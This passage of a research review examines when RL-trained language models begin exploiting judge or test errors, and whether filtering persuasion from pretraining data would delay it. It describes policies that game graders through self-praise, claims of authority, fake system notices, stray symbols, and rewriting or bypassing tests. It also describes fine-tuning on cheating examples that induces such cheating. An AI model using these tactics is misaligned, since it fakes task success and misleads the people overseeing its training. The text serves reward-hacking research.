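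The rest of the delay probably has another cause, and the obvious candidate is how often the policy produced each feature at the start. The lexical feature was already present in some VerInstruct answers before exploitation took hold. The odds ratio hardly reflects this frequency. If 1% of good answers and 2.2% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be almost the same as in the example above, but the policy would have about a tenth as many chances to earn the bonus. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) puts frequency at the centre of a measure called exposure, which it uses to predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first. Frequency is also what a persuasion filter seems most likely to change.

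The six runs show an association between the odds ratio and the onset of exploitation, but Wang and colleagues didn't vary the odds ratio to test whether it affects the onset. Experimenters could do so by fine-tuning two copies of the policy to praise themselves equally often, one mainly in good answers and the other mainly in poor ones. If the onsets still differed widely, the association between self-praise and answer quality would matter apart from how often the policy praises itself.

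### Biases that are hard to produce

After onset, the incidence of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was format on VerInstruct, which spread slowly.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias, and had the biased judges check the results. The model succeeded in 100% of trials for lexical, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They conclude that the policy's ability to produce a pattern limits how fast it can exploit the bias. A model that fails a third of the time when told what to write will also often miss the bonus when it doesn't know what the judge rewards.

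The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow run, and the 66% may be partly due to the biased judge being strict. The self-praise result is more informative. It suggests that being able to produce a pattern isn't enough for an early onset, since the model could praise itself almost every time it was asked but took at least 460 steps to begin doing so for reward.

This makes the instructed test an easy first step in comparing a filtered policy with an unfiltered one. If both can flatter on request 95% of the time, the second finding suggests that flattery should grow at a similar rate in both once it begins, and the filter would mainly affect when it begins. If the filtered policy succeeds only 66% of the time, its flattery will probably also grow more slowly.

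### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0. The rows on spread below give the steps at which the feature first reached each level of prevalence. The odds ratios again cover the first 60 steps.

| Setting and measure | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical: onset | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| HealthBench lexical: odds ratio | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
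| HealthBench lexical: spread from 20% to 60% | 139 to 168 | 93 to 111 | 80 to 100 |
| VerInstruct format: onset | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| VerInstruct format: odds ratio | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| VerInstruct format: spread from 20% to 30% | 171 to 311 | 171 to 311 | 169 to 312 |

A larger bonus brought the lexical onset forward, as expected. But the odds ratios fit the first finding badly. At α = 0.3 and α = 1.0, the lexical setting has the lower ratio but a much earlier onset. The order of the ratios agrees with the finding only at α = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the lexical setting has the lower ratio at all three values of α. The lexical ratio also varied between 0.79 and 0.91 across runs that differed only in bonus size, so differences of about 0.1 in the six-run comparison mean little.

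More than tripling the bonus barely changed how fast the format spread. This fits the second finding, since a bigger reward shouldn't help much if the policy's limited ability sets the pace. But the three-part structure may also have become more common regardless of the bonus, because the clean judge or the task itself favoured orderly answers. Counting how often the format appears in answers from the VerInstruct policy trained without a planted bias would distinguish the two explanations.

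Onsets are also hard to compare across values of α. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to 27% of answers earning the bonus at α = 0.3, 16% at α = 0.5 and 8% at α = 1.0. If Wang and colleagues kept the same gap thresholds throughout, a larger bonus would produce an earlier onset even if the policy behaved identically. This probably explains why the format onset moved from 316 to 262 while the spread of the format stayed the same. The lexical shift is real, because the lexical feature also reached 20% prevalence earlier. To compare runs with different bonuses, experimenters should define onset by the share of answers that exploit the bias.

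### A clean judge that is also a language model

The clean judge's errors cancel out of CHERRL's reward gap, which depends only on the bonus. They matter more for the odds ratio, because the clean score determines which answers count as good, and for any claim that quality stalled while the reward rose.

Two authors checked the clean judge by scoring answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, about a fifth of the planted bonus. This average can't show whether the clean judge already favours the planted feature. If it scored self-praising answers 0.1 too high, the true bonus for self-praise would be 0.6 instead of 0.5, but the average error would barely change as long as self-praise was rare. Comparing the errors on answers with and without the feature would show whether the judge has this bias.

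Policies can exploit such errors even when nobody planted them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The policy's HealthBench performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained against a stronger judge was still improving when training ended. CHERRL's late onsets leave enough time for similar exploitation, though its clean judge was good enough to raise the HealthBench score by 4.6 points when used alone.

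For some tasks, a reference score can be computed without a language model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can work out exactly which reasons mattered. One of their flawed scorers checked whether an explanation cited enough reasons but did not penalize needless ones, so the policy padded its explanations. By the end, the policy scored 0.940 on the flawed scorer, while its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Such a reference leaves no doubt that quality fell, but it requires a task with computable answers, and flattery has no effect on a scorer of that kind.

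### One run per setting

Arunkumar and colleagues also repeated their experiment with other models, software and random seeds. The padding scorer reduced the policy's accuracy in all ten repeats, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the size of the loss varied too much for the original figure to generalize. For CHERRL, Wang and colleagues report one training run per setting and mention no repeats with different random seeds, so nobody knows how far the onset at step 478 would move in another run.

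The timing of exploitation could vary a lot between runs, since chance alone shifted it in the repeated programming runs by Deng and colleagues. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited one of the judges in only one of three runs on the same hard problems. Those runs also differed in which patterns fine-tuning had made common, so chance may not fully explain the result. Still, a single run without exploitation, like each of the two in CHERRL, is weak evidence that a policy can't find a bias.

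The large differences in CHERRL are easier to trust than the small ones. Self-praise took more than 450 steps on both datasets, and runs would have to vary a great deal for chance to bring that down to 70. The difference between 68 and 91 steps on HealthBench could easily reverse if the runs were repeated. A persuasion filter might cause a large or a small delay, so the number of repeats needed depends on how much runs vary, which nobody has measured for this testbed.

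Wang and colleagues put their total training compute at about 2,000 H100 hours, or roughly 140 hours per run. This covers the eight settings, the policies trained without a planted bias and the runs with other bonuses. Five repeats of the self-praise run on one dataset would take about 700 hours, which looks feasible, though pretraining a filtered model would add to that.

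## Predicting which judge error is exploited first

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the judge and left the policy alone. Lyu and colleagues instead used judges whose errors nobody had planted, and taught the policy to produce certain bad answers at rates they controlled. They wanted to know which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first, and whether they could predict it before training. Their results matter for persuasion filtering because filtering would probably act mainly by changing how often the policy produces such answers when training starts.

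### Multiplying two rates

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. An error that the judge would always reward does no harm if the policy never stumbles on it, and a frequent bad habit does no harm if the judge always rejects it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern. The false-positive rate is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step in their experiments sampled 8 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 256 answers. Multiplying the propensity by the false-positive rate and by 256 therefore gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. All exposures below use this per-step scale.

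The product also gives a prediction about timing. If a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples, R, then

onset ≈ R / exposure

The pattern with the highest exposure should get there first, and halving a pattern's exposure should double the wait.

### Fourteen kinds of empty answer

The policy, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to solve maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one and judged whether they matched, and this was the policy's only source of reward. Earlier researchers had found that such judges sometimes accept text containing no answer. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of such text, including stray symbols, random characters, opening phrases with no reasoning after them, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and messages that pose as instructions to the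 grader. One program sorted answers into these families, and another checked the final answer against the solution.

Some of these families are crude persuasion, such as a claim of authority in place of a solution, while others, such as stray symbols, are not. A persuasion filter might make claims of authority rarer but should not change how often stray symbols appear, so the symbols would make a good control.

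Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers fell into one of the families, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts all of them. Lyu and colleagues raised the rates by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every family received each dose once (a Latin square). This separated a pattern's frequency from its appeal to the judge.

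Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems (hard and easy) and three seeded policies. Another nine tested three further judges on the hard problems, and the last three used an unseeded policy as a control. Before training, they estimated each propensity from 4,000 answers and each false-positive rate by submitting the pattern for 471 problems. They defined onset as the test at which the share of answers exploiting a pattern had risen by at least 5 percentage points and was still up by at least that much at the next test, ten steps later.

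The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, the highest propensity in only 2, and neither in 5.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate when predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues measured this by how often a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranked above a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the 24 runs with the four original judges, this happened 97.4% of the time when patterns were ranked by exposure and 93.7% of the time when they were ranked by the false-positive rate alone. Many of the false-positive rates were zero, and a rate of zero rules out exploitation whatever the pattern's propensity.

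A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how exploitable it was. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

The count of 12 out of 12 overstates the amount of evidence, because those runs started from only three seeded policies, and runs from the same starting policy share its propensities.

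### How much a lower propensity delays onset

Across the 12 first onsets, the slope of log onset against log exposure was −1.03, very close to the −1 that a fixed number of rewards would produce. The fitted line is approximately

onset = 282 / exposure^1.03

To see what this would mean for a filter, suppose a judge accepts 60% of answers that rest on a claim of authority, and an unfiltered policy makes such claims in 4% of its answers. The exposure is then 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 6.1.

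| Invented policy | Propensity | Exposure | Onset from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4% | 6.1 | step 43 |
| Filter halves the propensity | 2% | 3.1 | step 89 |
| Filter quarters the propensity | 1% | 1.5 | step 181 |

The last row is doubtful. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs, although the line predicts onset well before step 300 for an exposure of 1.5. Lyu and colleagues fitted the line only to patterns that the policy exploited, so it leaves out any that died away before being exploited. Seeded patterns tended to become rarer during training unless the judge accepted them. A filter that cut the propensity to a quarter might therefore prevent exploitation in a run of this length, whereas the line predicts only a delay.

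The number of rewards needed also varied. Patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by onset, and the winning patterns had collected them at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate implied by their starting exposure. Some acceleration is expected, because each reward makes the pattern more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the pressure towards accepted errors includes a term that grows with those errors' share of all accepted answers, so exploitation can lead to faster exploitation.

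A smaller experiment had a different result for rare patterns. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training models, describes it in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run gave a hidden bonus for a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
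|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (48% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

A word check never misses, so its false-positive rate is effectively 1. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2, but it was in nearly half of the stories by step 100, so 1.92 is not a general floor. Prime Intellect used a learning rate a hundred times higher than Lyu and colleagues, which probably explains part of the difference. The lowest frequencies are also uncertain because all of the percentages are multiples of 1 in 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared in only one story.

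The two experiments imply different effects for a filter that makes flattery eight times rarer. Prime Intellect found that above a frequency of about 1%, each doubling of the frequency made exploitation start only three to five steps sooner. If that held for persuasion, the filter would delay exploitation by about 9 to 15 steps. Under the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted, exploitation would take more than eight times as many steps to start.

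The different thresholds may explain some of this. Prime Intellect timed how long a word took to reach half of the stories, and the word was probably already spreading quickly for much of that time. When a pattern grows exponentially, halving its starting rate adds only one doubling time. Lyu and colleagues recorded onset after a rise of 5 points, so their onsets mostly reflect the slow early stage. A formula they based on exponential growth tracked those onsets somewhat less closely than exposure did (a rank correlation of 0.73, against −0.84 for exposure). A filter could therefore greatly delay the first signs of exploitation but have a proportionally smaller effect on when exploitation dominates, so experimenters should report both times.

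### Hard prompts and the value of one reward

All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard problems, which the starting policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. There was no exploitation on the easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 there.

GRPO explains much of the difference. Besides comparing each answer with its group's average, it divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer receives

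advantage = √( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and 0.54 if the judge accepts six. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

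Rejected exploits matter too, because training pushes the policy away from them. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability *f*, the pattern earns 1 − q above the average when it succeeds and falls q below it when it fails. Its average gain is

f(1 − q) − (1 − f)q = f − q

before dividing by the standard deviation. The judge must accept the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. A pattern accepted 60% of the time gains 0.39 on hard problems if q is 0.21, but loses 0.04 on easy ones if q is 0.64. The same claim of authority would spread in one run and fade in the other. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate with this expected gain, the figure of 97.4% for separating exploited from unexploited patterns rose to 99.3%.

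This means a filter could make flattery rarer, or make it clumsier so that the judge accepts it less often. Suppose one filter halves the propensity to flatter and another cuts acceptance from 60% to 30%. Both halve the exposure, but on the hard problems the second also reduces the average gain per attempt from 0.39 to 0.09. Making flattery clumsier could therefore delay exploitation more than making it rarer, and might prevent it altogether.

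Lyu and colleagues could treat the false-positive rate as a property of the judge because they seeded a nearly fixed text for each pattern. Two policies will flatter in different words, so a persuasion experiment would have to measure acceptance on each policy's own attempts. Wording can matter a lot, since some texts within a single family had false-positive rates up to 67 points from the family's average.

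Easy prompts may not block exploitation in a planted-bias testbed, although they seemed to in the maths experiment. Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of a writing task while rewarding the hidden word "silver". The word spread faster when the model could already do the task, reaching half of the answers after 47 or 51 steps, than when the model could still improve gradually, which took 58 or 77 steps. It spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the task was almost impossible.

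The likely reason is how the rewards combine. In the maths experiment, an exploit earned the same reward as a correct solution, so a policy that usually solved the problem had little to gain from exploits. Prime Intellect's bonus was added to the task score, so once every answer earns full marks for the task, only the bonus distinguishes them. CHERRL also adds its bonus to the clean score, so experimenters who used it might see more exploitation with easy prompts than with hard ones.

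Prompt difficulty can also distort a comparison between two policies. If filtering makes one policy slightly worse at the task, the same prompts become harder for it, and each accepted exploit brings a larger gain in reward. That would speed up exploitation in the filtered policy and hide some of the delay caused by its lower propensity to exploit. Experimenters should therefore check that both policies start with similar average scores.

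### Predictions recorded in advance

Lyu and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running ten further tests. In four of them, they repeated an earlier run but had a program reject one pattern whatever the judge decided, as if a developer had patched that error. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. The fourth result fits the argument about average gain. Exposure had predicted messages posing as system notices, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the policy had almost nothing to gain from the pattern, which stayed rare.

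In two of these runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had originally exploited first. The policy switched to another pattern, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. A persuasion filter could have a similarly small effect against a judge with many errors. If the filtered policy can't flatter well, it may soon exploit stray symbols instead. Counting only flattery would then make the filter look far more protective than it was.

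The other six tests each seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In the main runs, seeded text replaced about a quarter of the data. Lyu and colleagues chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. They ran each pair twice, and the table shows the first runs.

| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
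| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| 1 | Assurance that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| 2 | Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| 2 | Opening phrase only | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| 3 | Assurance that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

In the first two pairs, the judge accepted the losing pattern more readily, but the policy produced it much less often. In the third, the losing pattern was more common, but the judge accepted it only a third as often. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs. These runs are better evidence than the main runs because each started from its own fine-tuned policy, and because acceptance rate or frequency alone would have predicted the wrong winner for some pairs.

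The timing predictions were less precise. All six onsets fell within their predicted 90% windows, but the windows were wide, with a typical one running from step 44 to step 153. All six onsets also came early, at 62% to 73% of the centrally predicted step. With windows this wide, experimenters who compared only one run of each policy could easily miss that a filter had doubled the time to onset.

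### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not what happens afterwards. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the second pattern to reach onset did so 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's starting exposure was between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that reached onset first.

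The average-gain formula explains how this can happen. At the start, the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns in a pair gain from being sampled, and the more exposed one spreads faster. Once a claim of authority fills most of each group, the average acceptance approaches 61%, the rate at which the judge accepts that claim. Another claim of authority then gains almost nothing, while a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time gains about 0.29. A second pattern reached onset in six of the main and masked runs, and in all six the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

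This can happen only if the policy still produces the better-accepted pattern. In the first run of pair 1, the assurance of a proof disappeared from the policy's answers before it could take over, so the claim of authority stayed dominant. In the second run, which differed only in its random seed, the assurance persisted and took over.

With a persuasion filter, onset and ceiling may therefore have different causes. A lower propensity delays the first onset, while the final state depends more on which well-accepted patterns the policy still produces. A filter could have a lasting effect if it made the most convincing tactics so rare that they vanished before the policy had learned to rely on them. But as pair 1 shows, chance alone can produce the same result, so a lower ceiling in a single filtered run would be weak evidence that the filter caused it.

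### When nothing happens

None of the three unseeded control runs showed exploitation. In another unseeded run, against a judge known to be vulnerable, the policy produced only 5 answers from the 14 families in 76,800 attempts. If the fitted line held at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps to begin, or about a week on the hardware Lyu and colleagues used. That is a very long extrapolation, but it shows that a 300-step run without exploitation is weak evidence that none would occur later.

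EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into this problem on a larger scale. Its researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable test, and gave hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. They trained Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, allowing either a single attempt or repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the published example run, the gap between the flawed and the secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the weak tests missed.

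After fine-tuning on examples of other exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The models were similarly able to find exploits but differed greatly in their tendency to use them unprompted, much as with self-praise in CHERRL. A filtered model that can flatter when asked may therefore still be slow to try it unprompted.

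Both results point to a problem with the discovery version of the persuasion test. If a filtered policy never exploits its rater, the filter may have worked, or an unfiltered policy might not have exploited the rater in a run of that length either. Experimenters therefore need an unfiltered policy that reliably reaches onset before they compare it with other policies.

They also need a sound way to count runs that never reach onset. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset of such runs, which can understate the delay. Lyu and colleagues also fitted a survival model, which assumes only that onset in these runs would come after the last step. In that model, multiplying a pattern's exposure by 2.7 raised its chance of reaching onset at any given step about tenfold. The 95% interval was 5 to 59 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

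Rare tendencies are hard to measure. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,300. If a filter cut flattery from 1 in 2,000 answers to 1 in 20,000, a sample of that size usually would not show the drop. The obvious remedy is to sample more answers, which takes much less compute than training.

As a shortcut in a follow-up, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then corrected the resulting rate for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the earliest checkpoint, the estimated rate was about 100,000 times too low. The trend in the estimates perfectly predicted which exploits would become common, but the researchers considered this test too easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model fine-tuned on exploits from models that were not. They also used fine-tuning instead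 of reinforcement learning.

The underestimate arose because many early exploits were accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had been trying to solve the problem and happened to write code that fooled the test. By a later checkpoint, this share had fallen to 16.7%. If policies also first flatter by accident, perhaps through ordinary politeness, filtering out text about persuasion would not prevent the accidents that reward can reinforce. This supports the rival view that reward alone can teach the tricks, although the evidence comes from code and not from persuasion.

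### From patterns to policies

The best evidence that exposure predicts which error is exploited first comes from comparing patterns that compete within the same run. A filter experiment instead compares the same pattern across two policies, and its evidence that starting frequency controls when exploitation begins is more mixed.

The programming runs by Deng and colleagues are the main counterexample, since a higher starting rate did not always bring an earlier onset. Their threshold for onset was half of all answers, ten times the rise Lyu and colleagues required, so other influences had more time to act. They also compared different training recipes, which can change how many exploits the policy samples and how much each reward is worth. Two of their other findings fit the exposure account well. Sampling more answers per prompt brought onset forward, as expected if the number of rewarded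 exploits matters. Starting with easy prompts also tended to bring it forward, possibly because this left the hard prompts concentrated later in training, where few correct answers competed with the exploits.

In experiments with CATCH (2026), a testbed of programming tasks with built-in loopholes, Lyu and colleagues also report evidence that the model's initial propensity to exploit the loopholes and the difficulty of earning reward affect when exploitation begins. Starting frequency therefore seems to be one influence on timing in code as well, but not the only one.

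The direct test of whether raising a propensity causes exploitation was inconclusive. In the 24 runs with the original judges, onset occurred in none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. Onsets rose with dose, as expected, but the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). All nine onsets involved only four families, so even the clearest possible result would have had a p-value of at least 0.017.

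Seeding is also a poor substitute for pretraining. It teaches the policy to reproduce a particular text shortly before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining on ordinary text about people would teach the policy to persuade in many different phrasings, and might also teach it when flattery is likely to work. Filtering the pretraining data could change both the tendency to persuade and the knowledge of when to flatter, while the seeding experiment changed only how often the policy persuaded.

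Seeding could, however, help separate these effects. Experimenters could fine-tune a filtered policy until it flatters as often as the unfiltered one, and give the unfiltered policy some extra fine-tuning on neutral text to keep the comparison fair. They could then train both against the same biased judge. If the delay disappeared, the filter had mostly worked by making flattery rare. If the delay remained, the filtered policy's flattery was probably less convincing or less well timed. Each policy would again need several runs. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five others, they were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe.

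## Two studies that changed what the model had seen before reinforcement learning

Lyu and colleagues made a policy more likely to give certain bad answers by seeding its fine-tuning data, but their direct test of whether this causes exploitation was inconclusive. Two other experiments changed what models had seen before reinforcement learning. In one, researchers fine-tuned models on worked solutions, a few of which involved cheating. In the other, a team at Anthropic trained models on documents that discuss cheating but contain no examples of it. Text on persuasion can also either demonstrate or describe it. A novel may show a flatterer at work, and a sales manual may explain why flattery works. A persuasion filter could remove either kind of text or both.

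### An arithmetic game with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the number game Countdown. The policy has to reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. The puzzle comes as two short Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a test that checks the answer. The policy returns both files and can change anything in them.

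During training, the policy earns a reward of 1 if the returned test passes, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The experimenters also compute a hidden reward, which is 1 only if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers. An answer counts as cheating if the test passes but the hidden reward is 0. The hidden reward is therefore an exact reference score, but the policy is exploiting a program, so persuasion can't help it.

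In one published example, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. One trained model failed to find a solution and changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another left the answer blank and rewrote the test so that it always passed.

### About 190 bad examples

Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although they could have edited the test at any time.

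The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a common way to clean training data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Those answers passed too, and made up 1.2% of the final set, or about 190 examples.

The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but several that had previously resisted started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next word and in 85.0% when it sampled at random, so the highest rate measured depends partly on how experimenters sample the answers.

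Fine-tuning also taught the models o4-mini's style of reasoning, so this comparison alone can't show that the cheating examples were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by removing those examples and repeating both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the hidden reward levelled off at about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. Another remedy, a strict instruction not to tamper with the test, reduced cheating but also reduced the hidden reward to zero.

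For this model, about 190 examples among 15,599 made the difference between almost no cheating and cheating nearly all the time. This is much clearer evidence than the seeding experiment that earlier text can cause later exploitation, though Khalifa and colleagues report the cleaning test for only one model. Cleaning was also unusually easy because a program could identify every cheating example, whereas no program can reliably identify every insincere compliment.

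### The same amount of data with more cheating

To vary how much cheating the models saw, Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples each and replaced honest solutions with cheating ones until these made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. They used three small models and kept the rest of the training the same. The table shows roughly where the rate of cheating levelled off during reinforcement learning.

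| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, cheating rose most slowly at the 5% dose. For Llama-3.2-3B, the dose changed only the speed, as in the "late, same ceiling" outcome for a filtered policy. In the two Qwen models, the lowest dose also lowered the ceiling. The same change in earlier data can therefore slow the rise in cheating with or without lowering its ceiling, depending on the model.

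One possible explanation is that a delay in cheating can itself lower the level cheating eventually reaches. As in the maths experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a policy gains little from cheating on problems it can already solve. A policy that starts cheating later has had more time to learn the arithmetic, so cheating helps it on fewer puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues' training records could test this conjecture. If it is right, the Qwen models should have had a higher hidden reward when cheating began in the 5% runs than in the others.

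A delay would be less likely to lower the ceiling in CHERRL, where even a perfect answer gains from the added bonus.

The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. The 5% set contained only 100 of them, compared with about 190 in the original set. Yet Llama-3.2-3B cheated in about 80% of its answers after the 5% set and in fewer than 20% after the original. Part of the difference may be because the 5% set also had fewer honest examples (1,900 instead of about 15,400), so the model had less practice at solving puzzles and more to gain from cheating.

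Honest examples may also explain why Qwen2.5-3B cheated less after fine-tuning on a set that included some cheating. Without fine-tuning, it learned to cheat in about 60% of its answers. After fine-tuning on the 5% set, which had 19 honest solutions for every cheating one, its cheating levelled off at 19%. Similarly, the balance between flattery and plain answers in the fine-tuning data might have more effect than a persuasion filter.

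The comparison appears to rest on one run per dose for each model, so the small differences could be due to chance. Changing the training recipe can also delay exploitation by as much as a change in earlier text might. When Deng and colleagues used their simulator to reorder the same programming prompts, training ran 96.6% longer before exploitation took over.

### One resistant model and two kinds of cheating

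Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even after the fine-tuning that led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat almost constantly. A rewritten test always passes, so the models' exposure to successful cheating depended entirely on how often they tried it. The same 190 examples may have led Llama-3.1-8B to try less often than Qwen, or its attempts may have failed for another reason, such as badly formatted files.

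Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or post-training might explain the resistance. This would fit the idea that a model's earlier training affects how readily it learns to exploit a rater, but nobody has identified which part of that training matters. The researchers also did not test this model at the higher doses, so it may simply have needed a dose above 1.2%.

The models trained in these two ways also cheated differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's examples, rewrote the test in nearly all of its cheating answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reward alone, always changed the target instead. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only cause. If they are, removing demonstrations of one tactic may lead a policy to another, much as blocking a pattern did in the maths experiment.

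Cheating also spread to tasks not used in the reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues gave three models problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and showed them some of the tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after both training stages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. The models mostly cheated by writing the expected outputs directly into their code. They had cheated differently in Countdown, which suggests they had learned a more general tendency to satisfy the test in any way that worked. A language model identified these cases, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the rates are less certain than those for Countdown.

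### Documents about a model that cheats

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking is enough to make it reward hack. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and rater exploitation is one form of it. The researchers describe their results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and the models they used are now old.

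The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. One set (149.9 million tokens) describes a fictional world in which Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and the other (92.3 million tokens) describes a world in which it never does. Neither set contains demonstrations of reward hacking, and both mention it about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should mostly reflect the documents' claims. The difference in size probably matters little, because most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens.

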